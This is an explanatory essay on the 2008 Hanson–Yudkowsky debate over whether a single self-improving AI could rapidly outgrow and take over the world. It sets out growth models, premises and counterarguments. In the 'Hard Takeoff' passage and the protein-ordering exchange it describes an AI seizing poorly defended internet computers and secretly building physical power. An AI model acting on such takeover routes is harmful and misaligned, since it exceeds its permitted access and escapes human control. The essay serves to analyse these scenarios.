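# Robin Hanson's "What Core Argument?" and the 2008 dispute over a fast, local intelligence explosion

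## The 2008 debate and the case Hanson was answering

"What Core Argument?" is a post that the economist Robin Hanson published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 10 December 2008. It disputed the idea that a single artificial intelligence (AI) might improve its own design so quickly that it would outgrow everything else in the world within weeks. Hanson had been publicly arguing the matter for about a month with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the blog's other main writer. The underlying idea goes back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than us at all such activities could design better machines still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage that Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes. The phrase now covers any feedback loop in which AI improves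 AI and progress speeds up sharply. The transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is usually called "takeoff". Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long a takeoff would last and, above all, about how many people and firms would share in it.

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and, according to Reason's *Robin Hanson* page, had worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals remain good for people. The two had argued about the subject in June 2008. The main debate began on 12 November with Hanson's "Fund UberTool?" and ran until mid-December, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. Yudkowsky's institute reprinted the posts and some of the comments in an ebook, Hanson and Yudkowsky's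 *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also includes the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

They agreed about a good deal. In a stocktaking post of 18 November, Hanson wrote that both of them thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both thought it would bring almost unprecedented risk. What divided them was the chance that one AI, written directly by programmers, would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. (That was Hanson's guess at his opponent's number. Yudkowsky's own word, two weeks later, was "likely".)

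### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary business plan in "Fund UberTool?". He defined one type of tool as "aiding" another when people use the first to improve the second. Aid can be circular, as when better lathes help make better drills, which help make better lathes. When the circle is short and the aid strong, a whole set of tools may improve in a burst. Hanson wrote that such bursts usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been big and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

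Now a firm called UberTool approaches a venture capitalist. It has chosen a set of tools that help one another unusually well, and it proposes to spend millions pushing them through such a burst in private. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements for its own tool developers. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries, at which point it will have more or less taken over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of doing this.

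The next day Hanson named the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as the person who, to his knowledge, had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He also had foresight. At a demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email. If a head start in a self-improving technology could let a small group displace everyone else, Engelbart's team was well placed to do it, but it displaced nobody. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at making tools.

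Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have changed the outcome. He argued in "Friendly Teams" that most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and that these accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He therefore asked why anyone who laughs at UberTool's plan should take seriously an AI that follows the same plan in a basement.

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". He argued that Engelbart's loop left out the part that mattered, the hidden brain processes that produce a good sentence or a new idea. A word processor spares the writer a fight with the typewriter but does nothing for those processes. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into that fight, a hoped-for gain of 20% shrinks to 2%, and only the 2% carries over into inventing the next tool. A small team also takes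 most of its technology from the outside world. If it creates only 1% of the progress that it uses, a 50% boost to its own staff speeds up its progress by half a percent. Yudkowsky wrote that things would be different if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work that the outside world now does. This answers the analogy fairly well, but Yudkowsky had in effect agreed that clever tools in human hands would not let a small team get far ahead, so his whole case now rested on what happens when the machine does the thinking.

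### Fast and local

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", published on 1 December, Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades, probably including machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. By "local" he meant that all this would happen inside one AI or one project, which would leave everyone else behind. Hanson's objection was to the locality, though Yudkowsky remarked that most people who rejected the scenario did so because of the speed.

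An intelligence explosion can be fast without being local, or local without being fast. A technology might transform the whole economy in a couple of years without putting any one firm in control of it, or one firm might slowly pull ahead of its rivals over decades. Hanson expected something like the first case, which is itself a fairly radical forecast.

It came from his work on the very long run. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had fitted the history of world output to a handful of "growth modes", long periods in which the economy doubles at a fairly steady rate. He gave the popular version in June 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. On his figures the number of human hunters doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. So growth sped up some 250-fold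 with farming and 60-fold with industry, and each changeover took much less time than the old mode had needed for a single doubling. Another change on this pattern, Hanson wrote, would have the world economy doubling in somewhere from a week to a month. (His ratios imply something a little slower. Fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months.)

He thought the most likely cause was the brain emulation, or "em", a computer model of a particular human brain detailed enough to think as that person would. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so an invention that let firms copy a skilled worker as they copy software would affect every industry at once. Ems could have this effect without being smarter than people, because firms could make them in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person, and the cost of running them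 would fall as fast as the cost of computing.

Hanson did not expect the first project to dominate this new economy. His blog post "Outside View of Singularity", published on 20 June 2008, gave three reasons why the advantage of going first had shrunk with each new growth mode. The economy now doubles in fewer generations, so pioneers can multiply for fewer generations before others catch up. Latecomers can now learn a new method, whereas its owners could once spread it only by displacing them. Trading partners also gain together. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal on everyone else. In "Emulations Go Foom", on 22 November, Hanson added that he could hardly see the leading em project getting much more than a year ahead.

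Shulman disagreed in the comments, arguing that the first project could choose a few loyal experts and copy them by the million, forming a cartel more cohesive than any human organisation has ever been. Hanson answered that ideologues split into factions and twins fight, and that a project seeking profit would choose people for their earning power. Neither could point to much evidence. The exchange shows that it was in doubt whether an intelligence explosion would be local even on Hanson's favoured route to machine intelligence, before anyone brought in an AI that rewrites itself.

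### The improver that improves itself

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was graphing the wrong thing. Growth rates, he argued, are the output of some process of improvement, and if that process changes, there is little reason for the old curve to continue. He had made this argument in June, in the essay that the ebook calls "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He defined an optimisation process as one that can hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Randomly arranging the parts of a car will almost never produce something that travels, but an engineer can do so regularly. Natural selection and human thought are both optimisation processes, and both have stayed nearly fixed while their products accumulated. Natural selection produced cats, for example, but cats did not change how natural selection works. People produced science, which improved their habits of thought but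 did not change the wiring of their brains. Occasionally a product did alter the process, as sexual reproduction did in his standard example, and Yudkowsky held that these rare events opened new epochs in the history of life.

An AI that could redesign itself would end this separation. Suppose somebody gives it the engineering problem of finding a better way to store and retrieve memories than some method X. If the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the answer in itself and work on later problems with a better memory. Recursive self-improvement is the repetition of this step, with the AI using its abilities to improve those same abilities. (A "seed AI" is one designed to start the process.) Yudkowsky rejected the reply that humanity has been improving itself in this way all along, because advances such as farming fed more inventors without redesigning their brains.

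He explained the difference with a bond. It pays $10 a year, and the owner spends the money. After one year the bond has returned $10, after two years $20, after three $30. With *m* for the yearly payment and *t* for the time, the total return is

*y* = *mt*,

a straight line. Now let the owner put each payment into more bonds. The return in any year then depends on how much has already piled up, and the equation becomes

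d*y*/d*t* = *my*,

where *m* is now a rate of interest. Its solution, starting from one unit of money, is *y* = *e*^(*mt*), which is exponential growth. If the bond cost $100, thirty years of spending the interest yields $300, while thirty years of reinvesting it yearly yields about $1,645. The bond is the same in both cases; only the destination of the interest has changed.

Yudkowsky used the bond to show the effect of closing a loop; he did not think anyone could predict a real AI's future by solving such an equation. He then applied the lesson to history. Natural selection, an improver of roughly constant strength, seems to have improved our ancestors' brains at a steady or gently rising pace. Human brains, roughly constant for ten thousand years, have produced technology at an exponential pace or faster. Since growth was already compounding with a constant improver, he argued, it would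 be very odd to get the same curve once the improver was improving too.

He wrote that one would instead get one of two extremes: "From our perspective it should either flatline or FOOM." One of his examples of flatlining was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. When run on its own code, it may become 50% faster, but only once, because speed does not make it any better at finding the next improvement. Another was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, which modified some of its own rules of thumb. Those rules then made a few further modifications before the process stalled.

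His example of the other extreme was a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.9994 more on average, the reaction dies away; if it produces 1.0006, the reaction grows. After ten thousand rounds, the first reaction has a quarter of one percent of its original neutrons and the second has four hundred times as many as it started with, although the physics is the same and the two rates differ by only about a tenth of a percent. A young AI would be below the threshold for growth, and its programmers would have to keep improving it. At some point its improvements would begin to set off further improvements, and the AI would no longer need the programmers.

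A gradual takeoff would fall between these outcomes only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate (each further unit of effort producing less improvement than the one before), and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect that. For this step, the boldest in his case, he gave examples of both outcomes and an intuition that the gap between them is narrow, but he did not calculate its width. His reason for expecting the jump to be local was also brief at this stage. He argued that the early cascade can run through code, which the AI can rewrite, but not through human brains, which it can't. This explains why the AI would leave humans behind, but not yet why it would leave other AIs behind.

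### Three arguments that fit on a T-shirt

On 9 December, the day before Hanson's post, Yudkowsky condensed the case into three T-shirt slogans in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." One of his tests for an argument was whether he could still reduce it to a slogan after all the analysis. If he could, the argument probably did not depend on every detail being right.

One argument is about recursion. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months when people do the research, what happens when computers do it? Yudkowsky asked much the same question in a 1996 essay. By 2008 he found the wording "horrifyingly naive" as an account of how progress works, but he kept it because it conveys the main point, that the future contains a feedback loop that the past lacked.

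Another of Yudkowsky's arguments concerns chimpanzees. Their brains are very like ours in design, yet we are vastly more capable, so capability must rise steeply between them and us. He gave a fuller version in his posts of 1 and 2 December. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Evolution also did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If each step up in intelligence required many times more brain or time than the last, there ought to be some sign of it in that record, and Yudkowsky saw none. But the record is of blind selection. He allowed that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where evolution had not, and called this a small loophole. It looks larger than that, since programmers and AIs would be designing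 deliberately.

The remaining slogan, about hardware, is that humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, while an AI might increase its computing power a thousandfold all at once. In "Hard Takeoff" Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind. It makes its first leap without recursion, by taking over the poorly defended computers on the internet or finding a legal way to rent as many as it wants. Even if ten thousand times the hardware makes it only ten times faster, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to its code takes effect on all the new machines as well.

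Yudkowsky stressed that these arguments are, "to some extent", alternatives, so a hard takeoff (his other name for the fast kind) could follow even if only one of them were true. He thought people tend to get this backwards, and cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes on lawyers, who avoid telling a jury that the defendant had one motive or another or a third because it sounds weak, even though "A or B or C" is always at least as probable as A. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-three chance of being true, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one was.

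But these three arguments are not independent. If better mind designs become much harder to find, recursion stalls and the steep slope above the chimpanzee flattens. All three support speed, but only the hardware argument bears directly on locality, because rivals cannot use a computer that one AI has seized and defends. The other two could hold even if a dozen projects crossed the threshold within months of one another, so they don't establish the single runaway project that Hanson found so hard to believe in.

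## What the post said and how Yudkowsky replied

"What Core Argument?" fills three pages of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook. Hanson began by noting that people kept asking him to return to the core of the argument, and he answered that "there's just not much there". The post goes through several of Yudkowsky's arguments and gives Hanson's reasons for doubting each, but his main complaint was that none of them led to the particular thing Yudkowsky wanted him to believe. In the comments he told Yudkowsky, "You need to make a direct and clear argument." The ebook reprints five of those comments, which are in some ways more useful than the post because each man has to explain his numbers.

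### Twenty orders of magnitude

As Hanson understood the claim, someone might soon design a seed AI that would grow from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world within about a week. He guessed that its capability would have to rise by over twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten), "or sixty doublings". These figures don't quite agree, since twenty orders of magnitude take about 66 doublings. To fit 66 doublings into a week, the AI would have to double its capability about every two and a half hours.

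When Yudkowsky questioned the figure of twenty orders of magnitude, Hanson explained that by capability he meant total capacity to do things, something like economic product. He reasoned that the world has roughly ten orders of magnitude of people (nearly seven billion at the time), so anything that could take over the world must have about that much more capacity than one person, and the AI would presumably begin with far less than a person's. He didn't say how much less. For the total to be twenty, the AI must begin with one ten-billionth of a person's capacity, which is an odd starting point. An AI that began with a thousandth would need to grow by only thirteen orders of magnitude. It might need to grow even less if it could win by surprise, since it wouldn't have to out-produce everyone it conquered.

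Yudkowsky thought twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded wrong, except perhaps at the tail end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected it to take some years to push the AI up to a critical point. He allowed two to six orders of magnitude between that point and nanotechnology, and some more afterward. Two to six orders is seven to twenty doublings. If those happened in a week, there would still be a doubling every eight to twenty-four hours, but this is a much smaller claim than the one Hanson was attacking.

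They also seem to have been measuring different things. Hanson measured output. Yudkowsky's two to six orders of magnitude come before the AI has any new way of making things, so they presumably describe how well or how fast it thinks. His scenario therefore needs some way of turning thought into output, which the two had already argued about on 2 December, under Hanson's post "Whither Manufacturing?". Hanson pointed out that the more manufacturing depends on distant suppliers, the harder it is for an AI to build equipment undetected. Yudkowsky replied that it could order proteins by mail from commercial laboratories, and that ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, are fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson answered that this was a lot to expect of a week-old box. With no visible achievement beyond ordering a few proteins, it would have to know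 how to use them to build a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's next comment in the ebook is about how much computing power a mind needs and doesn't address this objection.

### Specialists and precedents

Hanson wrote that growth this fast, over so wide a range, was far beyond what the vast majority of AI researchers, growth economists or other specialists would estimate. He cited no survey, though he was very probably right. Two days earlier, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post "True Sources of Disagreement", they had argued over whether such expert opinion mattered. Hanson said that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of how whole economies grow and were in the best position to judge. Yudkowsky accepted appeals to the evidence behind a particular model, but he would not defer to the profession as such, because everything its members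 had studied was human. He added that most economists would probably laugh at Hanson's model of growth with machine intelligence as well as at his own. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, one of the guest authors, as a referee, but Hanson preferred his colleague Garett Jones, who had already read Hanson's growth paper and liked it.

Hanson's appeal to specialists rested on a rule he had set out on 3 December in "Test Near, Apply Far". New concepts are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases, where there is plenty of data, before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked how anyone following this rule could have anticipated human intelligence, using only ideas validated before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. The concession was fair, but it weakens his case because it means the rule can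 fail for just the kind of event in dispute. Still, it gives no reason to think that Yudkowsky's untested concepts would do better.

Hanson also objected in the post to Yudkowsky's choice of precedents. Yudkowsky had compared the arrival of self-improving AI with the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept that comparison. He gave his reasons at more length in a 2013 post, *Foom Debate, Again*. His own precedents were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the last three occasions on which the world's overall capacity began to grow much faster and kept doing so. He took from them a "useful if weak" expectation that such events are very rare, that their gains have been spread more and more equally, and that they come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations. Dozens of other factors have come and gone over the last few million years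 without any such effect. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more new factor, and Hanson saw no special reason to expect it to be an exception.

Yudkowsky's list instead contains the occasions when the basic structure of the world's best optimisation process changed, which excludes farming. Hanson objected that deciding which changes count as basic is a matter of judgement, and that people should train such judgement on the economic literature about growth. Yudkowsky called this sort of dispute "reference class tennis", in which each player has a favourite analogy and neither can make the other give it up. He preferred to ask how a particular mechanism would work.

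The choice of list nearly settles whether the explosion would be local. Hanson had written in November that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, while farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller lead. So Yudkowsky's precedents suggest one winner, while Hanson's suggest many. Neither list is much of a sample, since Yudkowsky's has two cases, Hanson's has three, and both include the origin of humans. Yudkowsky's list also doesn't support a fast explosion, because human minds took millions of years to evolve, so any argument that it would take a week had to rest on how the AI itself would work.

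### The bumper and the car

Hanson suspected that the whole dispute was about how much of a mind's power lies in its architecture and how much in its content. He used "architecture" to mean the most important and least modular features of a system's design, and "content" to mean the many small modular features and pieces of knowledge that it accumulates. One clever team might leap ahead if a few deep insights about architecture can transform a mind, but that is much harder to imagine if minds improve mainly by accumulating content.

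Hanson looked for Yudkowsky's answer in "True Sources of Disagreement", where Yudkowsky wrote that he had exhausted himself asking how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights". Hanson quoted what he took to be the conclusion. In it, Yudkowsky called the brain a haphazard product of "idiot evolution". He wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors and that most possible minds are nothing like ours. He added that a week sounds short to a human but contains 10^49 Planck intervals, units physicists use for extremely short times. Hanson said he felt like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who hears how vast the universe is and lets the visitors have her liver. He granted that a process as stupid as evolution had probably left substantial improvements to architecture for others to find, but said this didn't show how much architecture matters compared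 with content, or how easy it would be to find a long series of powerful improvements quickly.

Yudkowsky protested that the passage had nothing to do with the question about insights, which was just what he had been thinking about that day. On 11 December he answered that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insights. His one example was the Bayes net, a way of representing causes and effects so that a program can reason about them from evidence. He admitted that he had not yet said much on the blog to support this point. So Hanson had misread the passage, but he was right that it did not contain the argument he was looking for.

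The comments also take up the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, which Hanson said he did not yet understand. Yudkowsky replied that mind design had not met diminishing returns by the human level, though he did not claim it never would. He expected it to go some way further first, because human intelligence is not privileged and has many visible flaws. Hanson could not see why flaws should mean that returns weren't diminishing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could get past the human level just by correcting those flaws. He said that scientists devote very little of their mental work to key insights, and the rest goes on red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom. Cutting out this waste, he argued, would speed up the thinking part of science by at least three orders of magnitude.

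Hanson answered that he could tell when a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Yudkowsky's thousandfold figure was a guess. An AI that never rests can work 168 hours a week, about four times a scientist's forty or so. The remaining factor of 240 or so has to come from not following red herrings, which is harder. A scientist usually finds out that an idea is a red herring by following it, and an AI that could tell in advance would already have much of the ability that the argument is supposed to explain. The slowness of neurons is better evidence for room above the human level, and Hanson quoted that point without disputing it. He had less reason to dispute it, since his own forecasts already included whole communities of ems running faster than people.

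### A foom that takes two years

On 9 December Hanson had published "Two Visions Of Heritage", a sketch of their outlooks in which Yudkowsky's future ends with "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky said that the sketch did not represent his views "even poorly", and on 11 December he set them out himself in *What I Think, If Not Why*. That post lists his positions without justifying them. More than half of the positions concern the values of a Friendly AI, but several are about takeoff.

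He held that a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human does. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and later it could learn from material available electronically. At some point it would become capable of strong, sustained self-improvement, and its abilities would then rise rapidly to near the limit of its hardware. He thought this would happen by the time the AI could write its own textbooks of AI theory, and probably well before. He still thought that a foom, if it happened at all, would be fast by human standards, but added that "the core argument does not require one-week speed" and that a foom lasting two years would be enough.

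Yudkowsky had based the figure of a week on how many steps a computer can take. A processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century. Before looking at any details, he saw no reason to expect the number of steps a foom needs to fall within that fairly narrow range. It would probably take less than a week or more than a century, and if it took more than a century, some faster AI would overtake it. He called this a "pretty naive version" of the argument. It assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. In his own example, the AI orders proteins with a 72-hour turnaround, so a single order would take three days of the week.

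In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reader named Venu asked why the same reasoning did not lead Yudkowsky to predict that no AI would foom, since most self-modifying programs do not. Yudkowsky called the question reasonable and referred Venu to his earlier posts on recursion and hard takeoff. Counting processor steps can at most show how long a foom would last, and the case that one would happen still depends on those posts.

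Neither man worked out what growth rate two years would imply on Hanson's own figures. Growing by twenty orders of magnitude in two years means doubling every 11 days. In the comments on "True Sources of Disagreement", Hanson had just repeated his guess that the economy of the next growth mode would double every week to month. The slower foom therefore grows no faster than the em economy he expected. Yudkowsky's two to six orders, spread over the same two years, would mean a doubling time of between five weeks and nearly four months, slower than Hanson's forecast. Hanson could hardly object to the rate, though he could still doubt that growth would continue for 66 doublings or that it would all happen inside one project.

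He objected instead that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still discussing a local foom, and that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Some other readers cited Apple and Google's source code as examples of companies keeping secrets, but another asked what the project would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless it changed the AI's goals.

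On Hanson's measure, an AI growing steadily over two years would have about the capacity of one person after the first year, so the world might well not notice it by then. It would reach the capacity of a million people with four of the twenty orders of magnitude, and so a fifth of the time, remaining. That leaves about five months in the two-year version and a day and a half in the one-week version. Five months is long enough for a government to act, or for a rival with the same idea to make progress. One commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* observed that the longer a foom takes, the likelier it is that another has begun somewhere else, however well the first project keeps its secrets. Yudkowsky could give up the one-week timescale and keep his conclusion, but only by relying much more heavily on secrecy and slow rivals.

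### The case as a chain of premises

Yudkowsky never set his case out as a single chain of reasoning. Put together from his posts and comments, it runs roughly as follows.

1. People will build an AI that can work on its own design, and will improve it until it can carry on without them.
2. There is a great deal of room for better minds above the human level.
3. Past some point, the AI's gains in ability will outpace the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.
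4. The resulting growth will take weeks, or at most a couple of years.
5. No other project will match the AI or share in its gains during that time.
6. The AI will be able to turn its lead in thinking into physical power before anyone stops it.

Hanson largely accepted the opening premise. He expected brain emulations ("ems") to come first, but later granted that an AI's ability to redesign minds would be something new. The 2008 posts also support the claim that intelligence above the human level is possible, and Hanson conceded much of this when he agreed that evolution had probably missed substantial improvements.

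For the third premise, Yudkowsky offered real arguments, from the history of human evolution and from how chain reactions behave near their threshold. These show that a runaway process is conceivable, but not that an AI would be above the threshold. A reader in the later discussion thread *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom* noted that the scenario seems to assume the AI gets smarter faster than insights get harder. The reader's own intuition was that each step up would be harder than the one before. Hanson made the same point with his bumper example. He also doubted the growth mathematics and Yudkowsky's claim that chip designers don't need the latest chips to keep up their pace.

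The remaining premises have less support. The count of processor steps gives the fourth some support by showing that a human week is not a natural unit of time for a computer. Yudkowsky had argued for the fifth on 3 December, saying that AIs with different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. That may explain why a leader's gains would not spread, but not why a second project could not make similar gains by itself a month later. The sixth rests mainly on the mail-order proteins and is close to bare assertion.

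Yudkowsky could fairly object that he needs no core argument if several independent considerations each make his conclusion likely, and he had offered his three T-shirt arguments in roughly that spirit. But those arguments describe alternative routes to rapid growth, so they mostly support the third and fourth premises, and a single AI takes over the world only if every premise holds.

Both men's estimates therefore require strong views about the premises. If we accept the first two premises and treat the other four as equally probable, with each judged on the assumption that those before it are true, each of the four must be more than about 84% likely for the conclusion to be more likely than not. For the conclusion to fall below 1%, where Hanson put it, each must be less than about 32% likely. A reader who gave each an even chance would put the conclusion at about 6%, which is too low for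 Yudkowsky's "likely" and at least six times Hanson's figure.

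## Fast: does self-improvement outrun diminishing returns?

Hanson's broadest objection to a fast takeoff, in "What Core Argument?", was that dozens of factors in an economy develop together and many speed one another up, yet "usually it all adds up to exponential growth". Anyone can pick two factors that help each other, leave out the rest, and get a curve that accelerates to infinity. A real foom would require feedback "much stronger than contrary muting effects". He didn't say how much stronger, and in 2008 nobody had the data to work it out.

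### Researchers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky had offered an equation of just the kind Hanson distrusted. Human engineers work at a roughly constant speed and have made chips exponentially faster. Now suppose the engineers are programs running on the chips they improve. If *y* is the natural logarithm of a chip's speed, human engineers raise *y* by about the same amount every year. Engineers who run *e*^*y* times as fast raise it *e*^*y* times as quickly:

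d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*, so *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

Here *C* is a constant that depends on the starting speed. As *t* approaches *C*, *y* grows without limit, so the chips become infinitely fast on a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes an older version by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that needs only arithmetic. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the second. The third takes six months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

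Yudkowsky meant neither this nor the bond as a forecast. No real chip becomes infinitely fast, and a chip factory takes just as long to build when its designers think faster.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about the real chip industry. Chip designers already use computers to design better chips, so this feedback loop seems to have existed for decades without producing anything faster than exponential growth. If designers need each new generation of chips just to keep up their pace, then a steady pace takes more and more computation, which is a case of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky called it a myth that they need the latest chips. Hanson answered that Jed Harris, whom he described as a chip expert, seemed to disagree.

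The question matters less than either of them thought. The chip industry never tested Yudkowsky's equation, because its designers still thought at human speed. But as Ord notes, keeping up Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) has taken ever more labour and capital. That is good evidence for Hanson's muting effects, whoever was right about the chips.

### Between flatline and foom

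A simple family of equations tests Yudkowsky's claim that only a coincidence could produce anything between fizzling out and exploding:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*^*p*.

Here *y* is ability, starting at 1, and *p* sets how strongly present ability feeds into further gains. If *p* is 1, twice the ability gives twice the rate of improvement. If *p* is lower it gives less than twice, and if *p* is higher it gives more. (Yudkowsky's chip equation belongs to this family. Written for the speed of the chip instead of its logarithm, it is the case *p* = 2.)

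| *p* | Ability at *t* = 0.9 | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow by twenty orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 61 | 20 billion |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 10 | 990 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 46 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 10 | just under 1 | just under 1 |

With *p* = 2, ability becomes infinite at *t* = 1. With *p* = 0.5, it never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. The first doubling takes 0.83 units of time, and each later one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. Ability keeps growing for every value of *p* between 0 and 1, so diminishing returns in this sense don't make it level off.

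Yudkowsky was right that a permanently exponential takeoff needs *p* to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. But a soft takeoff doesn't have to be exponential, only slow enough for people to follow, and that depends on how far ability has to rise. Moving *p* from 0.9 to 1.1 only halves the time for a thousandfold rise, which is within the two to six orders of magnitude that Yudkowsky expected before nanotechnology. The same change cuts the time a hundredfold over Hanson's twenty orders of magnitude. The range of *p* between fizzling and exploding is therefore narrow if ability has to rise as far as Hanson estimated, but fairly wide if it has to rise only as far as Yudkowsky expected.

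A real AI could still stop improving, as EURISKO did. Under a power law, possible improvements never run out, but Ord points out that this is only a by-product of the formula. If the formula also includes a term for the limits of the hardware, the training data or the starting design, growth can stop at any level.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer in 2013 in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a long paper that the ebook reprints. It examines the returns on reinvested cognitive work. An AI uses some of its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these let it do more thinking. If the return on each round is large enough, the process sustains itself; otherwise it dies away unless somebody outside keeps supplying resources.

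Yudkowsky reviewed the evidence on human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs, and thought that on the whole it favoured an explosion. He also asked both sides to write down their return curves, so that each could say which curves history had already ruled out. He argued that although science has not sped up in proportion to the number of scientists, this may reflect how badly large groups work together more than what a faster or better mind could do. That distinction is fair, but the paper contained no measured curve for AI research, and Yudkowsky accepted the terms of Hanson's objection by making the whole question depend on the size of the returns.

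Economists have since given those terms a standard form. Ord starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, in which *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*).

The constant *δ* is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many of them achieve less than twice as much. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. Now let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency, or *CA*, and substituting this for *L* gives

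d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

If computing power stays fixed, the equation belongs to the same family as before, with *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth is faster than exponential when *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* at 0.5, a *β* of 0.3 gives *p* = 1.2 and an explosion, while a *β* of 0.7 gives *p* = 0.8 and growth slower than exponential. The model thus expresses Hanson's "muting effects" as two numbers that researchers could try to estimate. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, since *A* measures only how efficiently the AI can do a human researcher's work. An AI that also became more intelligent might do better than the equation predicts.

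### The time round the loop

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI got slightly better at research every second and used the gain at once. Ord objects that real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from thirty metres away, the volume rises in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Each cycle of AI research takes far longer, because a better training method doesn't improve the AIs doing the research until someone has used it to train the next model.

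He calls the time for one circuit the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of circuits can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so ability can't become infinite by then. Ability can have a vertical asymptote only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, as Solomonoff's two years, one year, six months and so on do. Even a fixed gain per circuit is then enough.

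If no doubling in Solomonoff's series can take less than three months, the doublings take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. Speed then rises sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth rather than an explosion. Ord expects roughly this pattern, with growth at the old human pace, then acceleration as AI takes over the research and shortens the loop, then a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau.

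A foom never needed an infinity, so none of this rules one out, but it does count against a foom in a week. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, but Ord expects those to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Loops that require a new training run take months, and those that require new chip-making equipment can take decades. Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows how much the number of rounds matters. His two reactors had diverged enormously after ten thousand rounds, but after a hundred they would have about 94% and 106% of their initial neutrons.

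The two-year version is more plausible. If a circuit takes two months, twelve fit into two years. They would produce Yudkowsky's two to six orders of magnitude if each multiplied ability by between 1.5 and 3.2, but to produce Hanson's twenty, each would have to multiply it by about 46.

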